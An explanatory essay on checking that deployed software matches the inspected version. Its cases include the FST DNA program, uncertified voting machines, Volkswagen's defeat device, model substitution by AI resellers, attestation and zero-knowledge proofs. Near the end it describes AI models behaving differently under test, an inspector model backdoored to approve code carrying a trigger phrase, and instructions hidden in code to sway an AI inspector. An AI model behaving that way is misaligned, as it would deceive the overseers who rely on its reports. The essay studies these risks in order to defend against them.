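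The comments are good evidence that the programmers weren't hiding the function from anyone who could read the code. But the laboratory didn't let any defence expert read it for five years, and its own check of the altered program was small. *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* (Adams, Lorenz and colleagues, 2019) reports that the laboratory compared the old and new results for twelve samples, two of which had a dropped locus. According to Chun, it also tested the new version on 1,246 people known not to have contributed.

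A test of twelve samples can easily miss an uncommon effect. Matthews and colleagues found that the function changed the verbal label, such as "limited" or "moderate", in 36 (2.9%) of 1,245 comparisons with people who had contributed. Twelve random comparisons would include at least one such change only about 30% of the time.

Courts have disagreed about FST. Chun admitted the evidence in 2023 and left the jury to weigh criticisms of the function. A Manhattan judge had excluded FST evidence in *People v. Thompson* (2019), while acknowledging that most of the New York trial judges who had considered the question disagreed. In 2022, a New Jersey appeals court reversed the conviction of a man sentenced to life in prison, partly because it found that scientists didn't generally accept FST. These judges were deciding whether FST was accepted science, so none of the rulings settles whether the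 laboratory should have reported the change. The change probably affected few verdicts, and the laboratory had good reason to act quickly, but it was wrong to decide by itself that nobody outside needed to know.

### Uncertified voting software in California

Voting machine makers in California needed state approval for each version of their software. In 2003, while state officials were reviewing an upgrade to Diebold's touchscreen machines, they learned from company employees that Diebold had already installed it. Hoffman and Reiterman (2003) reported in *Secretary of State Orders Audit of All Counties' Voting Systems* that at least one county had used unapproved software in October's gubernatorial recall election. The secretary of state, Kevin Shelley, ordered an audit of all 58 counties. *E-Vote Firm's Bill Comes Due* (Zetter, 2003) reported that Diebold had to pay for the audit of its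 own machines if it wanted the state to certify a new model.

In December, Farber (2003) circulated *Report on the use of uncertified software in California voting machines*, an account by someone who had attended the meeting where officials presented the audit's first results. The audit found that all 17 counties that used Diebold equipment were running at least one program version that the state had not certified.

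Shelley took action against Diebold in 2004 and asked the state's attorney general to open a criminal and civil investigation. The Los Angeles Times' *State Blocks Digital Voting* reports that Diebold apologised for using unapproved software in Alameda County but disputed Shelley's accusations, saying it had been "open and forthcoming" with officials. The audit shows that California's certificates didn't reliably indicate what software its voting machines were running, and that nobody had routinely checked. It doesn't show that any of the software miscounted votes, since an uncertified version may be better than the certified one.

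Diebold wasn't the only company with this problem. According to ABC News' *California Challenges E-Voting Systems*, Debra Bowen, a later secretary of state, said Election Systems & Software had sold 972 machines of an uncertified model to five counties in 2006. The state had approved an earlier version of the machine, so a county official could easily have assumed the approval covered the new one.

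### When to inspect again

Requiring an inspector to approve every new version before anyone installs it delays updates. Suppose the lender updates its program every month and an inspection takes three months. The lender will always be running a program at least three months old, and criminals will have three more months to exploit any security flaw that an update fixes. If the lender instead installs updates without inspection, then after a year the inspector's report will describe a program twelve updates out of date.

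Keeping an old version also caused problems in California. A flaw in vote-counting software from Premier, the renamed election business of Diebold, silently deleted votes in Humboldt County. Premier had emailed its customers a way to avoid the problem, but the county's chief election officer, who took the job in 2007, never saw the email. Route Fifty's *Flaw in vote-tallying software silently deletes votes* (2009) reports Premier's claim that it had repeatedly urged its Californian customers to install a corrected version. Premier said three counties declined and got the state's permission to keep the old one. If that is right, those counties ran software with a known fault even though they followed the rules.

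Most regulators compromise by requiring a full inspection only for major changes. The US Election Assistance Commission lets makers of voting machines skip full testing for a "de minimis" change, meaning one that doesn't materially alter how the system works or how reliable it is. An accredited laboratory has to agree that the change qualifies. The US Food and Drug Administration requires a new review of a medical device if a change to its software could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It generally doesn't require one for changes that only strengthen security.

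These rules work only if someone can tell in advance which changes are major. The programmer who broke FST was making changes that seemed minor, and deleting just a couple of words produced impossible results. The number of changed lines is therefore a bad measure. The FBI's working group on DNA methods uses a better one, under which a modification is "material" if it may have a consequential effect on results. By that definition, a laboratory has to compare results before and after the change but doesn't have to repeat the whole validation. An official from the New York laboratory testified that the changes to FST were material in this sense and that its performance check was enough.

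An owner has an interest in calling its own changes minor, so it would be safer for the owner to report every change and let the inspector classify it. Comparing two versions of the source code line by line takes minutes, and an AI model can help by looking for side effects elsewhere in the program. For urgent security fixes, a regulator could let the owner install the update at once, as long as the inspector receives it the same day and the owner can go back to the previous version.

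Programs that keep learning need a different rule, because they may change every day. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", but exempts changes that the owner planned and documented beforehand and the original assessment covered. The inspector approves a range of possible programs instead of a single one. This is practical, but harder to do well, because the inspector has to judge versions that don't exist yet.

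### Checking machines in the field

Even good rules about updates don't stop someone from secretly replacing a program. Gaming regulators have long had to deal with this, because anyone who can alter a slot machine can steal from the casino or its customers. Regulators keep the hash of each approved program. Their agents visit casinos, compute the hashes of the programs in some of the machines, and compare them with the approved hashes.

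Agents can't check every machine, but they don't need to. Let f be the share of machines that someone has altered. The chance that a randomly chosen machine is unaltered is 1 − f, and if there are many machines, the chance that k randomly chosen ones are all unaltered is (1 − f)^k. The chance of finding at least one altered machine is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 1% of machines are altered and agents check 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

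| Share of machines altered | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 99.99% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

The total number of machines isn't in the formula, so 300 checks work about as well for a million machines as for 10,000. If there are only 1,000 machines and ten are altered, the chance of finding at least one is slightly better, about 97%, because agents never check the same machine twice. But random checks are a poor way to find a single altered machine. Agents who check 300 of 1,000 machines have a 70% chance of missing it.

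The formula assumes that each check works. If 1% of the machines run an altered program that has a 50% chance of fooling the agents, for example by reporting the approved hash, then 300 checks find at least one of those machines only about 78% of the time. The formula also assumes that nobody can predict which machines the agents will choose. A cheat who knows about a visit in advance can restore the approved program before the agents arrive and put the altered one back after they leave.

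All 17 of California's Diebold counties had uncertified software, so an official who compared the versions in any one of them with the state's list would have discovered the problem. But this kind of field check compares files, so it can't catch an approved program written to behave differently under test.

### Volkswagen's two kinds of driving

Volkswagen put such a program in about half a million diesel cars sold in the United States. American regulators measured a car's emissions in a laboratory, with its wheels turning on rollers while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software detected the test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during it. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases.

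Volkswagen's software recognised the emissions test from ordinary measurements. The regulator's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. On rollers the wheels turn but nobody has to steer, and the speeds follow a published schedule. The test has to be predictable so that results for different cars are comparable, but this also makes it easy to recognise.

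Repeating the laboratory test more often or more carefully wouldn't have helped. Comparing hashes wouldn't have helped either, because the car in the laboratory and the cars on the road ran the same program. An inspector who read the source code might have found the instructions that detected the test, but they could have looked legitimate. A car may need to detect rollers because its stability control could otherwise respond as if the car were skidding.

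The researchers who exposed the software were studying whether diesel cars could be clean in everyday use, not looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, wanted to answer that question for European governments and chose cars sold in the United States. It commissioned West Virginia University to test a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. Between March and May 2013, the university's engineers measured the cars' emissions in the laboratory and on the road.

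On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the American limit allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Such a small sample was enough, and even one car would have been, because Volkswagen had installed the software in every car of these models (f = 1 in the sampling formula).

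The measurements showed that the cars behaved differently on the road, but not why. Hills, cold weather or a faulty part might have explained some of the difference. According to a timeline in a presentation by the university's engine research centre, CAFEE (2019), the centre submitted its final report in May 2014, and Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December. The matter was settled only in September 2015, nearly 16 months after the report, when Volkswagen's engineers admitted the deception to Californian regulators.

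Many other carmakers may have cheated on emissions tests as Volkswagen did. ICCT's *Reassessment of excess NOx* reviews about 1,400 tests that government authorities ran on European diesels in controlled settings. In 85% of the tests on one generation of cars and 77% of those on early versions of the next, emissions exceeded a level that ICCT considers suspicious. These results don't prove cheating in any particular car, but they suggest that passing the official test told buyers little about a car's emissions on the road.

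Inspectors of other programs can also take measurements under ordinary conditions. The lender's inspector could send test applications through the public website, from ordinary addresses and over several months, so that the program can't distinguish them from real ones. The same precaution makes sense for AI models. A language model may behave differently under test even if nobody programmed it to, because test questions often don't look like the ones real users ask.

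### Making the outcome checkable without trusting the software

The road tests worked because the engineers could measure a car's exhaust without knowing anything about its software. In *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (2006), Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack of the US standards institute NIST turned a similar idea into a requirement for voting systems. They call a system software-independent if an undetected change or error in its software can't cause an undetectable change in the election's outcome. They recommend that election officials prefer such systems and avoid others.

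The definition allows the software to be wrong, or even rigged, as long as a wrong outcome leaves evidence that someone could find without trusting the software. Rivest and Wack also define a stronger version, in which officials can use that evidence to correct the outcome without rerunning the election.

Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, gives optical scanning as an example. Voters mark paper ballots, a scanner counts them, and officials keep the paper. If the scanner's software miscounts, the ballots still show how people voted, and officials can count them by hand.

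They rarely have to count them all. Say a scanner reports that candidate A beat candidate B by 52,000 votes to 48,000. If A didn't really win, and the scanner cheated by reading votes for B as votes for A, it must have misread at least 2,000 of the 100,000 ballots, or 2%. Suppose the scanner keeps a record of how it read each ballot, and officials compare 150 random ballots with these records. By the same formula as before, the chance that they find at least one misread ballot is

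1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95.

In this election, checking 300 ballots gives auditors a 99.8% chance of finding a discrepancy if the scanner misread enough ballots to change the winner. If they find one, they can check more ballots and, if necessary, count them all. A closer election needs a larger sample, because the scanner could change the winner by misreading fewer ballots.

With software independence, people have to trust the paper instead of the program. Somebody has to guard the ballots, since anyone who can replace them can make them agree with a false count. If a machine prints the ballot, voters have to check what it printed. And officials will miss even a detectable error if they never look for it, which was the weakness of the printed receipts in the Philippines.

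With good audits, an election's outcome doesn't depend on whether an inspector was honest and competent, or on which version of the software was running. In Humboldt County, volunteers discovered that votes had been deleted when they scanned the paper ballots and counted them with separate software. The voluntary federal guidelines for American voting systems have included software independence since 2021. Inspecting the voting software is still worthwhile because it can prevent faults, and a recount is expensive and may damage voters' confidence.

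Some other decisions can have a similar safeguard. A driver who doubts a breath test can in many places ask for a blood test. A defendant who doubts one DNA program can have an expert analyse the same data with another, although two programs may disagree without either containing a mistake. Decisions under the lender's original rule are even easier to check, because anyone with the payslips can see whether the applicant earns at least €1,500 a month.

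Most lenders, however, use software to predict who will repay, and they have no equivalent of a ballot box to check its answers against. The lender learns of a mistake if the program accepts someone who then defaults, but nobody finds out if it refuses someone who would have repaid, because there is no loan to repay. An employer likewise never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job. A fault that causes wrongful refusals can therefore go unnoticed for years.

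A lender could create some of the missing evidence by lending to a random 2% of the people its program refuses. If the program refuses 10,000 people a year, 200 would get loans. If 190 of those repaid, the program would clearly be refusing many people it should accept. But the lender would lose money on the loans that went bad, and few employers would hire rejected applicants at random. The experiment also measures only how the program treats refused applicants as a group, so it can't show whether any particular refusal among the other 9,800 was a mistake, or even whether the approved program made that decision.

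## Proving which program gave an answer when it runs on the owner's machines

A gaming regulator's agent can open a slot machine and compute the hash of its program. Outsiders can't do that with an online service, because the program runs on the owner's computers and they receive only its answers. Suppose the imaginary lender moves its program online. An inspector tests it through a web page in March, and an applicant uses the same page in April. Neither has the program file to hash, so they can't tell whether the same program answered both.

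If the lender invited the inspector to hash the files in its data centre, the inspector would learn little about which program answered a particular customer. A large AI service runs on thousands of computers, and the owner decides which one handles each request, so the inspector could find the correct file on one computer while a different computer answered the customer.

### Services that answered with another model

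Owners and resellers can save money by substituting a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to do it. A company can use a smaller model from the same family, or a quantized version of the advertised model, with its weights rounded to take up less memory. It can also substitute the cheaper model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues simulated these substitutions to see which tests would detect them, and didn't accuse any live service of cheating.

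In the summer of 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested 31 commercial services offering four Llama models. They chose these models because Meta publishes the weights, so they could run the genuine models themselves. Eleven of the services gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's weights. A model's name was therefore an unreliable guide to what a customer would get. The result doesn't show that the companies deceived their customers, because quantization, different software or a mistake could each explain such a difference.

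Unofficial resellers seem to be worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 resellers that researchers had used in 187 academic papers, often to reach models that were expensive or unavailable in their country. It examined three closely, and their models failed nearly half of its identity tests. Some of the 187 papers may therefore report results for a model that their authors never used.

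An owner may also switch models for reasons other than money. In September 2025, ChatGPT users who had chosen one model noticed that another was answering some of their messages. OpenAI said it was testing a system that sent sensitive and emotional conversations to a model better suited to them. This may well have been safer for those users, but an inspector who had tested only the model they chose would not have tested the one used for the riskiest conversations.

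The best-known public dispute concerned Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. When Meta released the model in April 2025, it advertised the model's second place on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The ranked version was an "experimental" one that Meta had tuned for conversation, and people couldn't download it. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, changed its rules and said Meta should have made this clearer. The version Meta had released came 32nd when LMArena ranked it.

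Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, so the substitution was not secret. But most people who saw the ranking would have assumed it described the model they could download. The voters could not notice the problem, because they were judging answers and had nothing to compare them with.

### Comparing the answers

An inspector who can't see the running program can compare its answers with those of the inspected version. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so one different answer doesn't prove that the programs differ, and the inspector has to compare many answers.

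Suppose the inspected model answers a certain question with "yes" half the time, and a cheaper model answers "yes" 60% of the time. The inspector accepts a 5% risk of accusing an honest service and wants a 90% chance of catching the cheaper model. If p is the share of "yes" answers from the dishonest service, the number of answers needed is about

(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 1.282 × √(p × (1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)².

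The numbers 1.645 and 1.282 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% and the 90%. With p = 0.6, the inspector needs about 210 answers. If the service sends only a fifth of its requests to the cheaper model, p falls to 0.52 and the inspector needs about 5,350 answers, roughly 25 times as many.

Real answers are longer than one word, so Gao, Liang and Guestrin used a test that compares whole texts. In the version that Cai and colleagues tried, the similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token, meaning a word or word fragment. The test then computes

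average similarity within the first set of answers + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

For the one-word example, this is 0.50 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.02, and for two sets from the same model it would be about zero. To check whether a result could be luck, the inspector mixes the two sets, splits them at random into two new ones and recalculates the difference, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a difference as large as the real one, the inspector concludes that the models differ.

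Gao and colleagues found that a test of this kind typically caught about 77% of the changes they tried, with an average of only ten answers per question. It did much worse against the substitutions that Cai and colleagues tried. For smaller models, it detected a quantized version less than 20% of the time. It did better on larger models, but when the service used the quantized version for only 20% of its answers, the test flagged it hardly more often than it would have flagged an honest service.

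Other methods also work best when the substituted model is very different from the original. A program trained to recognise models' writing styles can tell different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same family about 80% of the time. Cai and colleagues found that it did no better than guessing when one model was a quantized version of the other. Asking a model who made it is even less reliable, because the service can add a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA". Standard exams are also little help in detecting quantization. One Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge exam, and its quantized version scored 77.8%.

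A difference that small should matter more to an inspector than to a customer, who might reasonably ignore it. Two models that do equally well in an exam may still differ in how often they give a rare dangerous answer.

Honest services can fail these tests too. Cai and colleagues set two models to always choose the most likely token, which should remove the randomness, and sent 100 questions both to commercial services and to their own copies. The answers never matched exactly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the same question can get different answers even from one computer. This happens mainly because a service handles many customers' requests together. The number of requests affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. When the lab asked one model the same question 1,000 times, it got 80 different answers.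 After it rewrote the calculations so that the order never changed, all 1,000 were identical. An owner who did the same would make exact comparison possible, but the model would run somewhat more slowly.

Word probabilities are better evidence than the words, because even quantization changes the probabilities noticeably. They have to be compared with the genuine model's probabilities, which customers can't get if the weights are secret. An inspector with white-box access can record those during the inspection. But the public service also has to reveal its probabilities. According to Cai and colleagues, in March 2025 OpenAI showed customers probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and Anthropic showed none.

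All output comparisons assume that the service treats the inspector like any other customer. A dishonest service can recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, so the inspector needs new questions and ordinary accounts. Newer tests also try to measure partial substitution, in which a reseller sends only some requests to another model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tries to estimate the share of requests substituted, and used 16 models from ten families.

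A service can also give customers less than they paid for without changing the model. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often hide this text but charge for it. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a way to check whether a service used the amount of reasoning the customer chose. A model with the same weights the inspector tested may make more mistakes if it reasons less.

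### Attestation by protected hardware

Some processors can sign a statement, called an attestation, about which program they are running. The program runs in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When the program starts, the chip hashes the software and signs the hashes with a secret key that never leaves the chip. Anyone can check the signature with a public key from the manufacturer and compare the hashes with those of the program they expect.

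Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to connect an inspection to the answers that users later receive. The owner doesn't have to show the weights to the inspector, and the inspector doesn't have to show the tests to the owner. The procedure has five main steps:

1. An enclave starts from a published software image, creates a pair of encryption keys and attests to both the image and the public key.
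2. The owner and the inspector check the attestation. The owner then encrypts the model so that only the enclave can read it, and the inspector does the same with the tests.
3. The enclave runs the tests and releases a single overall result. It attests that this model, with this hash, got this result on these tests, and the attestation goes into a public log.
4. When the model goes into service, a new enclave loads it and compares its hash with the one in the log. If they differ, the enclave stops.
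5. A user sends an encrypted question and receives an answer, with an attestation that links the question, the answer, the model and its test result.

With this design, the owner can't train the model to pass the tests, at least the first time, because the owner hasn't seen them. The inspector never has the weights, so it can't leak them. The design also prevents anyone from accidentally deploying the wrong version.

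The prototype was slow because its enclaves, which Amazon provides, couldn't use graphics chips. Schnabl and colleagues ran a quantized Llama model with 8 billion weights at fewer than two tokens per second, compared with 202 for the unquantized model on a graphics chip. The cost per token was about 48 times as high. They expect enclaves on suitable graphics chips to reduce that to about five times as high. A simpler experiment by Cai and colleagues suggests the difference could be much smaller. They ran a similar model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without protection, and protection reduced the number of tokens per second by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests.

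If the full model is too large for the enclave, the owner can have a quantized version tested and use the full model in the service. Another attestation proves that the quantized version was made from the full model. It doesn't prove that the two behave alike, so the inspector's results may not hold for the deployed model. In the prototype, the quantized model scored 51.4% on an exam and the unquantized one scored 58.9%, though other settings differed as well.

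Apple already uses attestation on a large scale, mainly to protect privacy. When an iPhone has an AI task too big for its own chip, it can send the task to Private Cloud Compute, a service on Apple's servers. The phone first checks the server's attestation against a public log of approved software. Apple can add entries to the log, but it can't remove or change old ones without leaving evidence. If the server's software is in the log, the phone encrypts the request so that only servers running logged software can read it.

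Apple publishes the software images in the log, gives researchers tools for examining them, and offers up to $1 million for serious flaws. It has published the source code of only some components, so researchers have to study binaries for the rest. Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers. It says an outside observer monitors how it checks the hardware before use, but users still have to trust Apple more than they would have to trust any single company if several shared these jobs.

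With attestation, people trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever read the published software, rather than the owner's word. This works only if the owner can't get the chip's secret key. In October 2025 researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that could let someone with physical access to a server forge attestations for Intel and AMD processors, using equipment costing less than $1,000. Both manufacturers consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their protection, and neither announced a fix, so their customers have to rely on guards and locked doors. That is reasonable for a bank that rents computers from a cloud company it trusts, but much less reassuring in an inspection, where the owner may control the building.

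Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each relying party can choose which attestation to believe. This makes forgery harder but theft easier, because a thief can get the weights by breaking into any one of the enclaves.

### Commitments and the visa lottery

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the hardware. One part of the method is a commitment, which the Swiss voting system also used. The imaginary lender can commit to its income threshold by attaching a long random number to it and publishing the hash of the result. The lender can't later claim to have used a different threshold, and nobody can guess the threshold from the hash. Without the random number, anyone could hash every amount from €1 to €10,000 and see which one matched.

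The other ingredient is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. The lender could use one to prove that an applicant's refusal followed from their income and the threshold it had committed to, without revealing the threshold.

Kroll and colleagues used both in their redesign of the American visa lottery, which each year gives tens of thousands of people the chance to immigrate. In 2011 the State Department had to cancel its results because the program had chosen most of the winners from people who applied in the first two days. A simplified version of the redesign has four steps:

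1. After applications close, the department publishes commitments to the list of applicants, the selection program and a secret random number.
2. At a public event, people who don't work for the department roll dice to produce a second number.
3. The program combines the two numbers and uses the result to choose the winners.
4. Each applicant receives their result and a zero-knowledge proof that it follows from the committed list, the committed program and the two numbers.

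The department can no longer run the lottery forty times and announce the result it likes best, because only one result is possible after the dice roll. Applicants can check their own results without learning anyone else's name. But the procedure doesn't show whether the department added invented people to the list before committing to it. The faulty 2011 program would also have passed, because the department could have proved that it had followed that program exactly. Someone still had to read the program to discover that it favoured early applicants.

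### How a short proof can cover a long calculation

A zero-knowledge proof would be of little use for AI if checking it took as much work as running the model. Many proof systems avoid this by using the fact that two different polynomials (expressions such as x² + 3x + 2) can be equal at only a few values of x. Suppose someone falsely claims that (x + 1)(x + 2) always equals x² + 4x + 2. The two sides are equal only when x is 0, so a checker who picks x at random from a million numbers will almost certainly expose the error.

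The owner's computer turns the record of a calculation into polynomials that match only if every step was correct. The checker compares them at a random number. If their highest power is a million and the checker picks from 10³⁰ numbers, a false claim passes with a probability of at most one in 10²⁴. To avoid messages back and forth, the system instead gets the number by hashing what the owner has already committed to, so the owner can't choose one that makes a false claim pass. It also mixes random numbers into the polynomials so that the proof doesn't reveal the weights.

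ZKAudit, which Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and four co-authors published in 2024, applied such proofs to training models as well as running them. The owner commits to its training data and weights, and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can then ask a question that a program can answer, such as whether the data contain a particular copyrighted image, and receive the answer with a proof. The method worked for image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which were far smaller than the language models of the time. The proofs show only what the owner did with the committed data, not that the data were accurate or lawfully obtained.

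Proving that a particular large language model gave an answer was long impractical. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting about verifying AI, says that producing a proof used to take many orders of magnitude longer than running the model, but that research groups had greatly narrowed the gap in the previous two years.

### FlashProve

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a program that proves which model produced an answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists collaborators from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. The researchers tested FlashProve on the released version of Llama 4 Maverick, the model in the ranking dispute. If Meta had published commitments to both versions, anyone could have seen that they were different models.

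The owner first computes a commitment to the weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that this takes about 39 minutes per model and that the commitment can be used for roughly 16 million requests. For each answer, the owner repeats the calculation, records its steps and produces a proof. To check the answer, a user needs the commitment, the question, the answer and the proof, but not the weights or a graphics chip.

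Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. It is divided into many specialised parts called experts, and at each stage a component called a router selects one. FlashProve saves work by covering only the experts that ran, and also checks that the router chose correctly. The proof hides which experts ran, but not the model's architecture.

孙 (2026), in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*, a Chinese account of the technical report, compares FlashProve with an earlier system, VerInf, on the same model:

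| | VerInf | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | one DGX Spark, a small desktop computer | one H100 graphics chip |
| Time to produce a proof | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens | 58 seconds for one request, or 223 seconds for 24 |
| Size of proof | 93.6 GB | about 19 MB |
| Time to check | 17.7 hours | 17 seconds |

The two tests used different hardware and proved somewhat different things, so the table exaggerates how much of the progress came from better methods. Still, cutting the time to check an answer from 17.7 hours, which nobody would spend, to 17 seconds could make checking practical for many people.

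The headline speed of 110 tokens per second comes from the main test, where each request had up to 1,024 tokens, nearly all of them in the question. 孙 reports that each proof covered only the first token of the answer, and showed that the committed model gave that token its highest score. An owner who had to prove only this much could use the genuine model for the first token and a cheaper one for the rest. In a second test, FlashProve checked every token of the answer, and producing the proofs took no measurably longer. The speed was about 39 tokens per second, counting only the answer tokens it checked.

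Producing a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally. The technical report's baseline is reading the question, which takes less time per token than writing an answer, so the ratio might be lower for long answers. Even so, few customers would pay for a proof of every answer.

FlashProve has other limits:

- It can't yet handle a question and answer of more than 1,024 tokens in total, which is too short for most professional work.
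- It uses whole-number arithmetic. A service that rounds its numbers differently may honestly choose another token, and the proof will then fail.
- The owner produces the proof after sending the answer, so a user may act on a false answer before discovering that the proof is missing.

Users also have to trust the code that checks the proofs. Anthropic's Claude helped to build the system, and the team reduced the risk of mistakes by proving its main guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. But Pogorelec notes that the system exists in three versions (the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code) and that the team doesn't promise they all agree. The program that produces the proofs has not been formally verified. Faults in that program matter less for honesty, because a correct checker rejects a false proof however the owner made it, but they could reveal the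 weights.

According to Сизов (2026, *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*), neither Anthropic nor any other AI company plans to deploy FlashProve. Anthropic calls it "intermediate progress", as quoted in Constantin (2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*).

### Proving only a sample

Computing time is less of an obstacle for an inspector than for customers, because the inspector doesn't need a proof of every answer. As with slot machines, the inspector can check a random sample. If a service secretly uses a cheaper model for 1% of its answers, checking 300 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one substitution. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could produce 300 short proofs in under an hour, and the inspector could check them in about an hour and a half. Even if proving an answer takes 95 times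 as much chip time as generating it, proving one answer in every 1,000 adds less than 10% to the total.

Checking a sample of answers works only if the owner can't predict which ones the inspector will choose. The owner could commit to each question and answer when the service sends the answer, for example by publishing a hash every hour that covers all of them. The inspector would then pick a random sample and demand proofs. If the owner had used a cheaper model for one of these answers, it couldn't produce a valid proof that the model it committed to gave that answer. The owner might blame a missing proof on a computer fault, so the rules should set how many missing proofs count as a failure.

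*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies sampling inside a single calculation. The owner commits to a record of all the steps, and the checker asks to see the entries along a few random paths through it. This cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds for an image classifier and a language model with 7 billion weights. However, a few random checks can miss a false step that a full proof would expose.

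### What a proof leaves for the inspector

FlashProve can prove that the model behind a commitment gave an answer, but someone has to check that the commitment belongs to the model that was inspected. An inspector with access to the weights can compute the commitment from the file they tested and compare it with the published one. An inspector with only black-box access can ask for proofs of the answers to their own tests. Constantin mentions this as one of the uses Anthropic has in mind, since outside evaluators could confirm that they were testing the model that customers use.

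The answer also depends on the input, and most AI services add their own instructions to what the user writes. These can change the answer as much as different weights would. Suppose the second imaginary lender replaces its scoring formula with a language model and adds the instruction "Refuse anyone who has moved house this year". A proof would correctly show that the committed model refused an applicant, given that instruction. If the lender won't reveal the instruction, the applicant can't check the proof unless the lender also commits to the instruction and the proof system can handle hidden text. An inspector would have to read the instruction before the lender committed to it.

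Even then, the proof doesn't show that the model is fair or safe. If the lender commits to a program that refuses everyone over 60, the lender can prove that each refusal came from that program. Cryptography can prove some useful properties directly, such as that a program never uses an applicant's age, but the program might instead use the years since the applicant left school. Someone has to think of that possibility and judge whether it is acceptable.

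A proof of what one model did also cannot rule out that the owner was doing something else. Regulators might want an AI company to use its chips only for answering customers, not for training stronger models. 孙 notes that proofs of the answers would show that the company did that work, but would not rule out that it was also training a model on other chips.

### A sealed AI model as the inspector

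Even if the owner can prove with certainty which version of a program ran, it still has to show its secrets to an inspector, and the public still has to trust what the inspector says. In January 2025, Ilia Shumailov and six co-authors proposed that an AI model could be the trusted third party, in an arrangement they call a Trusted Capable Model Environment. Two parties agree on a model and on what output each of them may receive, then put their private information into a sealed environment. The model examines the information, releases only the agreed output and retains nothing afterward.

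For the imaginary lender, the agreed output might be a simple yes or no. The lender enters its source code, a consumer group enters the question "Does this program treat any customer number differently from the others?", and the model reads the code and answers. No human inspector sees the code, and the model can't take the lender's methods to a competitor or soften its answer to win future work.

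A sealed model might also have helped with METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic. If METR and Anthropic had agreed on a model, it could have read the complete evidence and reported whether METR's conclusions followed from it. Sceptics could have asked for another model to review the same evidence.

Short answers can still leak secrets if the inspector asks enough questions. Suppose the inspector can name any amount and ask whether the lender's threshold is above it. They can then find a threshold between €1 and €10,000 with 14 yes-or-no questions, because 2¹⁴ is more than 10,000. The parties must therefore limit the number of questions as well as the length of the answers, which also limits what the inspection can discover.

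The proposal can address more kinds of questions than a zero-knowledge proof can, but without the same certainty. No one knows how to write "Is this program fair to applicants?" as a calculation that a proof could cover. A model can attempt to answer it, but may be wrong. The owner also controls much of what the model reads, so the owner could hide instructions in the source code that cause the model to approve the program.

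People also have to know which model is in the sealed environment. That requires either attestation, which is vulnerable to physical attacks, or a proof like FlashProve's, which is still limited to about two pages of text. If an AI model inspects other programs, somebody has to inspect that model too, because its developer might have trained it to overlook faults in the developer's own products.

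But the problem doesn't have to repeat indefinitely, because many owners can use the same model as inspector, and one thorough examination of that model would serve for thousands of inspections. The model's weights can be public, because the secrets are in the programs it reads. Anyone could then test it on programs with known faults, as often as they like, and measure how many of the faults it finds. Human inspectors rarely have a track record that good, and they would notice repeated tests on the same program.

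These tests would measure the model's competence better than its honesty. A developer could train it to approve any program that contains a certain phrase, and testers would be very unlikely to find that phrase. The parties can reduce this risk by using models from several developers, preferably competitors, and investigating whenever one model reports a fault that the others don't. The owner and the opponent could each choose a model to examine the same code in the same sealed environment. A demonstration could settle some of the models' disagreements, but a human expert would have to look at the code to settle the rest.
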